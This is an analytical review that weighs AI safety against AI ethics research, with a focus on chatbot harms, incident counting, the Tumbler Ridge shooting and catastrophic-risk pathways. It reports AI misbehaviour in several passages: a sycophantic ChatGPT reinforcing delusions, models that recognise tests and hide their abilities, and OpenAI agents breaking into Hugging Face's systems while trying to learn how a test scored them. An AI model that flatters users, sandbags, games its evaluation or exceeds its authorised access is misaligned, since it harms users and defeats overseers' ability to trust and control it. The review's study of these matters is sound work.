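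Some harms to users are much more certain than others. A suicide is a documented event even when its cause is disputed, but a slow change in what a population expects from friendship is nearly as speculative as some of the catastrophes that critics dismiss.

### Orphan risks

Andrew Maynard, who studies risk and innovation, suggests why companies may neglect harms like these. His *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, a Future of Being Human preprint of July 2026, compares the safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta publish for themselves with the documents they publish to comply with the law. An orphan risk is one that matters to society but a company's safety system is not organised to address. Maynard calls the gap between the risks a company selects and those regulators select for it the "safety differential".

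Maynard's main example is persuasion. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, tracked it alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, with its own scale from low to critical. The April 2025 version dropped it because it did not fit a framework for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths. It returned in May 2026 as "harmful manipulation", in a document that OpenAI wrote in response to California's SB 53 and European rules. He finds little evidence that the risk had suddenly grown in the meantime, but regulators had begun to influence the list.

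He identifies four filters that determine which risks stay in a company's own framework: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. Emotional reliance would probably do badly on all four. It is hard to measure and audit, it is rarely fatal, and a company that discourages it may lose users to a more flattering competitor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) supports the broader point, finding that companies' frameworks concentrate on some risks and give less emphasis to others, such as unlawful surveillance and sexual images made without consent.

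OpenAI could reply that a framework for mass casualties should be narrow, and that the company covers persuasion through its usage policies and misuse investigations. Maynard accepts that OpenAI does this work but objects that it is discretionary, with no published thresholds or responses promised in advance. His criticism seems fair, and it supports binding rules at least as much as it supports more research. His example mostly concerns influence on large populations, including election interference, so applying it to a lonely user requires further argument. He also rewrote the paper from a draft made with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, even though the paper covers Anthropic.

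### Trust in developers

Adler's argument for addressing present harms should persuade even someone whose main fear is catastrophe. He writes that OpenAI and its competitors "must demonstrate they are trustworthy in managing risks today" if the public is to trust them with far more powerful technology. His main evidence is a sycophantic version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released and then withdrew in spring 2025. It reinforced users' delusions, and OpenAI later admitted that it had not tested for sycophancy. Researchers had known about the problem for years, and Adler says a test costs less than $10 in computing power.

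OpenAI's policy of releasing systems and learning from them also puts users at risk while the company learns. First Things' *The Twisted Consequences of Chatbots* quotes the company's admission that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, which the company says it learned over time.

A company that skips a cheap test for a known problem gives people reason to doubt that it will run expensive tests for unfamiliar ones. But a company that stops its chatbot from flattering users has not shown that it can control a model that recognises tests and hides its abilities, as Adler says some already do. OpenAI failed to contain its own agents in the July break-in, so it would be hard to believe if it claimed, as developers might, that it neglects small harms because it is concentrating on large ones.

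Adler wants companies to publish regular reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter, so that outsiders can judge whether things are improving. OpenAI's October 2025 figures on users in crisis did not allow this because they included no earlier numbers for comparison. The Center for Humane Technology's *OpenAI’s plans for “erotica” proves why trust isn’t enough* draws a stronger conclusion from his essay, that voluntary promises are not enough and laws are needed to ensure safety.

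### The distraction argument

DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded, published the best-known version of the distraction argument in a statement on the pause letter. The statement's signatories had also written "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. They argued that talk of imagined "powerful digital minds" drew attention away from the exploitation of workers, mass data theft, the rapid growth of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They called for rules that would force companies to disclose their training data and be accountable for their products' outputs.

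Dependence and delusion were not on that list, so applying the argument to chatbot users means extending it. One directly relevant passage in the statement warns that inflated language about AI deceives people into thinking a sentient being is behind the text and lures them into trusting it uncritically. If so, warnings about superintelligence could draw attention away from users like Brooks and also make such users more likely to believe what a chatbot tells them. This is plausible, though the statement offers no evidence that it has happened to anyone.

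Critics renewed the argument in 2026, when warnings from AI companies grew louder. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, says in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that building rules around "a future fantasy" would mean giving up on governing the technology we already have. Gebru told Democracy Now! that executives market faulty systems as superintelligent and lobby to regulate themselves, to avoid liability under existing laws. Her point matters to families who sue over a suicide, because their cases depend on courts treating a chatbot as an ordinary defective product.

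Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power at 10 per cent or more. This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but it does not answer Stilgoe, because a warning can distract people just as much when it is sincere.

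Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) test the claim about effects in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They reconstruct the argument as two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, leads companies to frame discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second is that these effects distract from present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. They find little support. Investment did soar, for example, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. On legislation, they note that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

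That last example is weaker now, because California enacted SB 53 the following year. One of the paper's authors also works for the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the letter that started the dispute. Still, the second premise does look weak. It assumes that attention is fixed, but concern about one danger of AI can lead people to ask about others. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real, because a measure such as removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent extinction.

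Lawmakers, at least, are still interested in chatbot users. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) counts around 100 chatbot bills introduced in American state legislatures this year, 16 of which became law. There might have been more without the warnings of catastrophe, and the number of bills is little evidence of where researchers and their funders put their time and money.

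## The case for one research programme and the case for two

People who agree about which harms come first can still disagree about whether the same researchers should study both kinds. Proposals to bring the work together take three forms. One is to define AI safety so that it covers every harm from AI. Another is for groups with different fears to support the same policies. The most ambitious is to create a single research programme with shared staff, data and methods. The first two don't require the third. Heart surgery and epidemiology are both branches of medicine, for example, and surgeons and epidemiologists can campaign together against smoking without being expected to share a laboratory.

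Most writers on the subject call the two groups "AI safety" and "AI ethics". AI ethics is much broader than research on chatbot users. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), the field formed around principles such as fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability, so findings about AI ethics may not hold for research on delusion or emotional reliance.

### One definition of AI safety

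Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. This definition would include both a study of how ChatGPT reinforced Allan Brooks's delusion and a test of whether a model can help a novice make a weapon. It excludes some work, such as research on who may legitimately hold power over AI.

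They judge a definition by whether it explains what unites the work that people already call AI safety, and by whether it helps to reduce harm. They argue that a definition limited to catastrophes explains this unity poorly, because much standard safety research, such as research on how models work internally, uses present systems and has no special connection with catastrophe. They also argue that it is poorly suited to reducing harm, because researchers who consider only catastrophic harm will pass over good projects on smaller harms.

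Someone worried about catastrophe may object that the broad definition would take resources away from the worst risks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that this work would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it did more to reduce harm. (They suspect that it would not.)

The reply is logically sound, but it assumes that funders can compare the merits of very different projects. A funder would have to weigh a safer chatbot for thousands of depressed users against a slightly smaller chance of a pandemic, and there is no agreed scale for doing so. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves point out that technical work is much easier to do, and to assess, on systems that already exist. Funders with poor information may choose the work they can assess, and research on catastrophes would then lose funding for reasons unrelated to its merit.

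Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *AI Safety for Everyone*, a review of published safety research. They searched two databases up to November 2023, followed references from 11 influential papers, and kept 383 of nearly 2,800 papers. The largest group concerned noise and outliers, meaning errors models make on messy or unusual data. Papers directly about existential risk fell within the smallest of the eight groups. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that equating AI safety with existential risk may discourage researchers who work on safety for other reasons, mislead the public, and make people who doubt predictions of existential risk resist safety measures in general.

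Their method makes the field look somewhat broader than it may feel to its members. They searched for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and engineers use "robust" very often. They also left out online forums where much of the discussion of AI safety takes place, a limitation they acknowledge. The review is good evidence that a large amount of safety work has little to do with extinction. It is less reassuring for chatbot users, because none of its eight types of risk is harm to a person through conversation. A broad definition of AI safety would include research on Brooks's case but wouldn't ensure that anyone does it.

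### Agreement on policy without agreement on reasons

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a political realignment. People concerned about existing AI and people concerned about future AI would unite as "societalists", who develop AI for the benefit of society. Their opponents would be "intellectualists", who value AI as an intellectual achievement.

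He suggests that societalists could work together on professional norms, on technical research useful for AI of any period, and on policy. He argues that if AI researchers learn to care about the effects of today's systems, and the norm lasts, they will also care about the effects of more powerful systems when those arrive. He therefore thinks it will often make sense to emphasise near-term problems, which AI researchers and policymakers find easier to take seriously.

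Baum's opponents were researchers who thought society's problems were somebody else's job, and they are less important now. The companies that dominate AI today sell products and say they want to benefit humanity, so they could call themselves societalists without changing anything. An alliance therefore needs more specific demands.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, explain how people could agree on such demands. They borrow the idea of an incompletely theorised agreement from constitutional law, in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. It suits urgent practical problems where the underlying disagreement is unlikely to end soon, and they cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an achievement that such agreements made possible. A law requiring AI companies to report serious incidents could work this way. One supporter might want to hear about suicides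 and another about escaped AI agents, and they could both back the law without persuading each other.

Stix and Maas warn that policymakers may treat a divided community as a collection of interest groups. They think such division hurt nanotechnology in the early 2000s, when a public dispute between the scientists Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley reduced the field to a caricature. By contrast, the technical and social scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems agreed on concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting them. Because those scientists already feared the same thing, their success is better evidence that a united front is valuable than that people with different fears can form one.

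Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, name policies that they think would serve both sides. Their present harms are mainly discrimination and loss of privacy, so it is worth checking whether the policies would also help chatbot users:

- **Red teaming**, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, can reveal both toxic replies and dangerous knowledge. It would miss compositional harms unless the law also required tests of long conversations.
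- **Liability** suits harm to users, who can sue. It is a weaker deterrent against a disaster costing hundreds of billions of dollars, because the company responsible might be unable to pay.
- **Government screening before release** fits both well, since one agency could demand a test of long conversations and a test of biological knowledge.

Tokson and colleagues also expect each concern to help the other politically. They argue that fear of catastrophe can win support for regulation from people who are not usually interested in privacy, and that legislators can amend a law about present harms when new dangers appear. This is plausible, but they offer no data.

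Ordinary risk management could give such an alliance a common format. Risk managers place each danger on a grid by likelihood and impact, so frequent injuries and rare disasters can both justify a response. However, the grid can't supply unknown probabilities, and some critics regard the choice of which risks to include as political.

### How separate the communities are

A shared research programme would require far more of people than a shared policy, and two recent studies measured how little the fields work together now. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept the 6,442 that matched a list of safety and ethics keywords and that a language model judged relevant, then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 people who had written at least two of these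 papers.

They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people from the same field. If two groups of similar size paired up at random, the figure would be about half, so the separation is large.

Roytburg and Miller describe the collaborations behind the 83.1 per cent figure as being between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, but 51 per cent of the authors in their network had used keywords from both lists. They also report that safety researchers collaborated within their own field 73.5 per cent of the time and ethics researchers 68.2 per cent. Those two rates combine to give exactly 83.1 per cent if every collaborator belongs to one field or the other. This suggests that the calculation either left out the authors with mixed records or assigned each of them to one field. Either way, the figure doesn't show many of the people who already do some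 work in both.

Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety researchers and ethics researchers. In any network where a few people publish a lot, many chains will pass through those people. To allow for this, Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels among the authors and measured again.

| Measure | Actual network | Labels shuffled |
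|---|---|---|
| Shortest chains between the fields that pass through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Shortest chains between the fields that pass through the best-connected 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs connected within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |

The last row is evidence of a real but moderate gap. The first two rows are less striking than they look, because the shuffled network depends almost as heavily on a small group of authors. Roytburg and Miller call the connection between the fields extremely fragile and point out that the top 1 per cent's share of chains falls to zero once they remove the 100 best-connected authors, but the same happens in the shuffled network.

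Researchers can also read each other's work without writing papers together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) came closer to measuring this in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* by examining the content of papers. The two, who had earlier written *AI Safety for Everyone*, collected 3,555 papers, half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from safety research. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it discussed the other field, and again on how far it combined the two fields' ideas.

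By these scores, 95.4 per cent of papers were "disengaged" from the other field. Another 72 placed the two fields' concerns side by side without discussing how they conflict, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call compartmentalised coexistence. They classed 59 as critical bridging, for facing the disagreements while looking for common problems, and 32 as radical confrontation, for trying to discredit the other side. Fewer than 2 per cent of ethics papers were confrontational, but that was more than four times the rate among safety papers.

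The 95.4 per cent is easy to misread because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a paper could get a low score because it was about noisy data and had no reason to mention ethics. Most papers in any science ignore neighbouring fields, and the study does not compare these two fields with another pair. The smaller categories are also uncertain. When the two researchers scored a sample themselves, they agreed with the model only moderately at first, and substantially after they had read its reasons and revised some of their own scores.

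Neither study set out to measure the gap between research on chatbot users and research on catastrophe. Psychiatrists who treat delusions and biologists who run laboratory trials often publish in journals that neither study covered. The gap between those two groups could well be wider than the one between safety and ethics researchers.

### The problems both fields study

Despite this separation, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found seven types of risk that both fields address, including opaque models, poor benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. The fields often have different aims in doing so. For example, ethics researchers want explanations that help a person affected by an automated decision, while safety researchers want to understand a model well enough to monitor and control it.

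Their classification separates two important risks to chatbot users, listing emotional over-reliance under ethics and sycophancy under safety. Brooks's case seems to have involved both. This overlap is a better argument for joint work than any count of co-authors, because a researcher who studied only sycophancy could make ChatGPT less flattering without learning whether people became less dependent on it, and one who studied only dependence could document the harm without knowing how to change the model.

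Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think the largest opportunity is a joint account of what evaluations can prove. Of the 163 papers that did not ignore the other field, about three-quarters from each side dealt with whether safety claims rest on good evidence. Ethics researchers object that tests of a model's output cannot measure its effect on people. Safety researchers have found that a tool meant to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true may instead detect something simpler, such as the word "not". Both groups worry about construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is said to measure.

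Researchers could also cooperate to study how safeguards interfere with each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups. So far, though, cooperation has mostly concerned values and governance. None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with making models robust against attack, while about a fifth of the disengaged papers did.

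Roytburg and Miller propose joint conference tracks, mixed review panels and shared benchmarks. They also want the two fields to exchange methods. Ethics researchers could use safety researchers' tools for inspecting models to audit them for bias, and safety researchers could use participatory design, in which affected people help shape a system, to decide which values a model should follow. How well these methods would work for emotional reliance or biological weapons is a separate empirical question.

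### The case for two programmes

Even Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that uniting the two communities may be neither feasible nor desirable, because they have different priorities and funding sources, and because independent research preserves a diversity of approaches. If one group relies on a mistaken assumption, the other may avoid it.

The difference in expertise is greater between these two kinds of harm than between safety and ethics in general. Researchers who study delusional spirals need to know how delusions begin and recede, and how to interview a person in crisis without making matters worse. Those who study whether AI could help a novice make a weapon need to know which laboratory steps beginners fail at and which instructions are dangerous to write down. Each skill takes years to learn and is of little use for the other job. A joint programme would have to hire both kinds of specialist,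 who might then work separately most of the time.

The two kinds of research would also need different rules about secrecy. Researchers studying harms to individual users keep chat logs confidential to protect the people who wrote them, but they can publish their conclusions, which helps doctors and families. In biosecurity the conclusions may be dangerous, because a detailed report on how a model helped one novice could help another. A joint programme that applied biosecurity rules to everything would keep useful findings from clinicians, while one that gave everyone access to everything would expose intimate conversations and hazardous instructions to people who do not need to see them. Separate access rules would solve this but remove much of the benefit of sharing data.

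The two groups may also disagree about what counts as adequate evidence. Stix and Maas give the example of a failure in a present-day system, which some researchers treat as a small-scale demonstration of future danger and others do not. Roytburg and Miller call the two fields' empirical standards "almost entirely disjoint", since safety researchers attack models to find catastrophic failures and ethics researchers audit them for bias. Clinical researchers can follow users over time, whereas biosecurity researchers depend on proxies such as uplift. A programme that required clinical evidence for everything would reject most work on catastrophe, while one that accepted proxies for everything would let through weak claims about chatbot users that better studies could have tested.

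The most serious danger of a joint programme is that it will judge both kinds of harm by a measure suited to only one. Scoring models by how often they refuse risky requests, for example, suits questions about pathogens, but it would also reward a chatbot for refusing to talk to a suicidal user. Roytburg and Miller's proposed benchmark partly avoids this by requiring a model both to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and to treat different groups fairly, so a good result on one cannot make up for a bad result on the other. The problem would return if someone averaged the results or a funder paid only for the cheaper half.

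Separate programmes have drawbacks too. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that when two fields divide the work, problems that belong to both can go unstudied, and each field may reinvent what the other already knows. Conflicts between safeguards are the clearest example of such shared problems. If a company monitored conversations more closely to catch would-be attackers, some suicidal users might stop being honest with its chatbot. A biosecurity team would have no reason to notice this, and a mental health team might not know why it was happening.

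These arguments favour a specialist team for each kind of harm, with some joint testing of the model both teams are trying to make safer. They don't favour a full merger, at least until someone shows it would produce better research.

### Evidence that would decide the question

Neither of the two studies of published papers compares the results of joint and separate work, so they don't show whether the separation does any damage. A direct test would give the same model and the same total budget to one joint team and to a pair of specialist teams, then have independent experts check the faults each reported. The case for one programme would be much stronger if the joint team found as many serious faults of each kind, plus conflicts between safeguards that the specialists had missed. If the joint team found fewer biological dangers because its members had spent their time testing long conversations,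 the case for two would be stronger. AI companies already test models before release, so they could run this comparison without creating a new institution.

Changes inside companies could provide evidence that is weaker but easier to get. Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend that AI laboratories stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. If a laboratory did this and published its staffing and tests from before and after the change, outsiders could see whether one kind of work shrank even though nobody had decided it mattered less.

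Researchers could also count how often a safeguard against one kind of harm makes the other kind worse. If this is rare, two programmes whose researchers meet occasionally should be enough. If it happens with every major model, somebody needs the authority to test for both kinds of harm together and to delay a release when the safeguards conflict.

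## How harms are found: reported cases and usage records against threat models

Researchers can only test for a harm that someone has noticed or imagined. Those who study chatbot users mostly start with a person who has been harmed and look for the cause, so they miss harms that nobody reports. Those who study catastrophic risks mostly work out what harm might follow from something an AI system can do, and they miss any harm that nobody thinks of.

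### Lawsuits, clinics and support groups

Lawsuits can produce unusually detailed evidence, because a family may hold the complete chat log and a court can order a company to hand over internal records. OpenAI faces dozens of private suits over suicides, mental health crises and acts of violence, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge as 8 states allege ChatGPT harms* (2026). On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight American states also sued, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged young users to harm themselves, reinforced delusions and helped people plan violence, and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety.

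No court has established these allegations. A complaint gives one side's account, and the case may end before anyone tests it. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) cites a CNN report that Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle lawsuits over suicides and other harm to teenagers. A settlement normally means no jury decides what part the chatbot played. Lawsuits also lag behind the product. Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is* notes that the states' allegations may all date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers.

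Clinicians can find out some of what a complaint leaves out. A psychiatrist who treats someone after a delusional episode can take a medical history and ask relatives when the symptoms began, which helps to show whether the illness started before the person used the chatbot. But each clinician sees few such patients, and only those ill enough to need treatment. Support groups such as the Human Line Project also hear from people who never saw a doctor. The project needed hundreds of accounts to see that few delusional spirals begin with someone looking for therapy. However, it cannot count the people who had similar conversations and came to no harm.

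All of these sources depend on someone recognising the harm. A man who believes his chatbot has made him a prophet won't report this as a delusion, and a woman who has slowly stopped seeing her friends may not connect it with her chatbot use.

### Counting incidents

Incident databases are meant to turn scattered cases into a record researchers can count. The AI Incident Database takes reports from contributors, and its volunteer editors group press stories about the same event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also runs a monitor that gathers incidents from the news. Mengesha and colleagues used both to see whether such records can show that a harm is getting worse.

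They begin by specifying who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event to count, and over what period. Their self-harm example covers conversations in which American users seek support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They ask in how many of these conversations per calendar year the chatbot would "encourage, or fail to discourage" such thoughts or acts. Because they count conversations, a case can be included even if the user comes to no physical harm.

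The OECD monitor contained eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Many entries repeated the same story, and others were composites, such as articles about how chatbots in general respond to suicidal users. After Mengesha and colleagues removed the duplicates and composites, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025, which is far too few to establish a trend in harm.

Adding up the harms described in the AI Incident Database's matching entries gave a total of two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two composite entries, one of them based on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. The publication of that statistic looked like a sharp rise in harm in the database.

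Even an accurate count of reported cases would not give a rate of harm, because it rises when more people use chatbots or journalists become more interested, as well as when chatbots become more dangerous. To separate these causes, Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many relevant conversations took place. OpenAI reports that 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied this figure to the estimated number of Americans using any chatbot, then multiplied by the share of ChatGPT's replies that OpenAI itself had rated undesirable.

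| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases left after removing duplicates and composites | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations in which users sought support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations in which the chatbot responded badly | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Bad responses as a share of those conversations | 60% | 33% |

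On these estimates, bad responses rose by a factor of about 1.7 while the conversations in which they could occur tripled. Mengesha and colleagues classify the harm as "mitigating", meaning that more people are exposed but each exposure is less dangerous. They give this classification a weight of only 58.6 per cent, with 31.6 per cent for no clear answer and 9.8 per cent for each exposure becoming more dangerous.

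The reassuring part of this result, the fall from 60 to 33 per cent, depends almost entirely on OpenAI's ratings of its own successive models. The calculation also assumes that every other chatbot, including companion apps popular with teenagers, improved at the same pace. OpenAI rated conversations it called challenging, so the ratings probably overstate how often ordinary conversations went wrong. The study shows more convincingly that raw counts mislead than that chatbots became safer.

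The databases also reflect the biases of press coverage. Mengesha and colleagues note that they over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English, so a teenager's suicide is far more likely to appear than years of growing loneliness. Mandatory reporting will not fill this gap soon. California's SB 53 covers only catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control, which would not normally include a user's suicide, and it does not require anyone to publish the reports.

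### Tumbler Ridge: from a flag to a decision

Companies can scan conversations as they happen instead of waiting for news reports of harm. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user in British Columbia who had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation cited in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the authorities. On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, five of them children at a local school, and took her own life. About 25 others were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

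OpenAI's rule was to alert the police only when an account indicated "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and it judged that the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account did not. In CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), the company says it tries not to over-enforce its policies because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and referrals raise privacy concerns.

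These problems grow quickly with the number of users. Suppose, with invented rates, that one in a million of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users is planning an attack, and that a detector catches nine in ten of them but wrongly flags one in 10,000 of everyone else. Each week it would flag 810 people who were planning an attack and about 90,000 who were not, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, expects stricter flagging to catch more innocent people. In CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), he recalls that automatic reporting of child abuse images wrongly caught parents who had photographed their child in the bath.

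In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's detector flagged the account, but the company lacked a reliable way to judge from a disturbing conversation what the person would do. That judgement looks easier in hindsight than it was, since the public knows about this account only because a shooting followed. Lawyers for the victims' families allege that OpenAI stayed silent because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands", according to Gulf News' *British Columbia sues OpenAI over Canada school shooting*. To judge the decision not to report fairly, outsiders would need to know how many similar accounts OpenAI had flagged and how many of their owners went on to hurt anyone.

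The ban did not keep the user off ChatGPT either. She had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police named her, according to Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet policy clinic, observes that moderation enforces a platform's own standards and is not a way of reporting dangers to the public.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). The company says it would have reported the account under its updated rules. It made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Without earlier figures, or any record of how many referrals proved justified, readers can't tell whether OpenAI's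 judgement has improved or it has lowered its threshold for referrals. OpenAI has promised a first Community Safety Report in early 2027, with updates every six months (Engadget, *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*).

British Columbia sued OpenAI in September, claiming that one call could have prevented the Tumbler Ridge shooting. This is uncertain, since the police had already visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns. The province also calls ChatGPT an unsafe product, although its attorney general says in Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge mass* that OpenAI has refused to let officials see the conversations. OpenAI is contesting an order from the provincial privacy commissioner to produce documents, according to paNOW's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*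 (2026). The public therefore knows very little about whether ChatGPT's replies contributed to the attack, though it knows a good deal about OpenAI's decision not to call the police.

The case falls between the two fields. The people who died were not the chatbot's users, so this was not an interaction harm to them. It also would not count as a catastrophe under SB 53, which requires more than 50 people to be killed or seriously injured.

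### From capabilities to harms

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, works forwards through six risks of catastrophe, defined as something like several million deaths or severe disruption to the global order. The method is close to threat modelling, but Chin calls it risk pathway modelling because "threat modelling" implies an attacker, and some AI risks have none.

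Each pathway links a hazard (a potential source of harm) to an event and then to its consequences. In the biological example, the hazard is an AI tool for biological design. The steps, in general terms, are these:

1. A developer builds the tool and releases it.
2. Someone with malicious aims uses it to help design a biological agent.
3. That person produces the agent and releases it.
4. The agent spreads, injuring and killing people on a large scale.

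Writing out the steps shows where someone could intervene. The developer could limit what the tool can do or check who is using it, and health authorities could prepare to contain an outbreak whatever its origin.

The pathway does not show how likely any step is. Researchers need other evidence for that, such as tests of what a model can do, and this evidence is disputed. Chin cites one review which found that the literature did not support the idea that public language models significantly increase the risk, and another paper which found that recent models can give significant guidance to a motivated attacker. Chin's historical precedent is the 2001 anthrax attack in the United States, which killed five people. The perpetrator had sophisticated equipment and specialist knowledge, and modern AI played no part. The scenario of several million deaths therefore rests mostly on reasoning rather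 than on past cases.

Where published evidence is lacking, researchers can consult specialists. A microbiologist can judge which step would stop a beginner, and a terrorism expert can judge who might want to try. In the Delphi method, a common procedure, researchers ask experts for separate estimates, show them each other's reasons anonymously and let them revise. This makes it harder for the most senior expert to dictate the answer.

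Mengesha and colleagues also turn to experts when data are missing, but they say researchers should offer no estimate if the experts cannot agree or if their plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude. Suppose a similar rule applied to a step in the biological pathway, and one biologist put its chance at one in 100 while another put it at one in 100,000. The researchers would give no estimate, but a company deciding whether to release the tool would still have to release it or hold it back.

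Experts also cannot assess a scenario that nobody has thought of. Chin acknowledges that each pathway shows only one scenario and that the paper assigns no probabilities. The six risks are already commonly discussed, and Chin included three of them because AI companies typically test for them. Starting from known risks is a sensible way to organise existing concerns but a poor way to discover new ones. Arguments about sudden loss of control seldom explain how the catastrophe would physically happen, so Chin had to borrow a fictional scenario in which a superintelligent AI creates biological weapons and builds drones.

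Imagining a harm in detail can also mislead people, because a detailed story often feels more likely than a vague one even though each added step makes it less likely. Someone who works backwards from a real case at least knows that the harm occurred.

### What developers and researchers overlook

Comparing the risks people name with the harms that occur is one way to test their foresight. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) did this in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, using model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and its limitations. They collected 461,181 cards from Hugging Face in July 2024. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and 96 per cent of those sections were exact duplicates, many of them just the unfilled template. The researchers used a language model to help extract 2,863 distinct risks from the rest, then compared these with 967 risks named by academic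 and industry researchers and with 869 events in the AI Incident Database.

Developers mostly wrote about technical problems, such as bias and the limitations of their models. These categories account for over half of the recorded incidents. Researchers paid more attention to governance, effects on society and threats to human agency, which together account for fewer than 15 per cent. Both groups paid too little attention to malicious use and misinformation, which account for the largest share of incidents (the categories overlap). Rao and colleagues suggest that these harms are hard to foresee because they depend on unpredictable human behaviour. If so, Allan Brooks's delusion and the novice's attack would both be hard to foresee, because each depends on what a person does as well as on what the model can do.

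However, the comparison uses news coverage as its measure of real harm. A lack of newspaper reports doesn't show that a researcher is wrong to worry about people gradually losing their independence, and the database cannot contain a pandemic that has not happened. Omissions from the model cards are ambiguous too, because a developer who leaves the template blank may have failed to imagine any risks or may not have bothered to write them down.

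Forward reasoning could have helped chatbot users as well. Researchers had known about sycophancy for years before Brooks's case, and someone could have described the danger in Chin's terms. The hazard would be a model that has learned to win approval, the event would be a long conversation in which it keeps confirming a false belief, and the consequence would be a delusion. A company that had written this down would have had a reason to test long conversations before anyone was harmed.

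### The first field cases

In 2026, researchers studying catastrophic risks gained real incidents to work backwards from. The most serious was the July break-in, when OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability entered Hugging Face's systems without permission. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' behaviour in an August 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. It found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that their main aim seemed to be to understand how the test scored them. METR could look for a motive in what the agents had done and written, instead of having to assume one as a threat model does.

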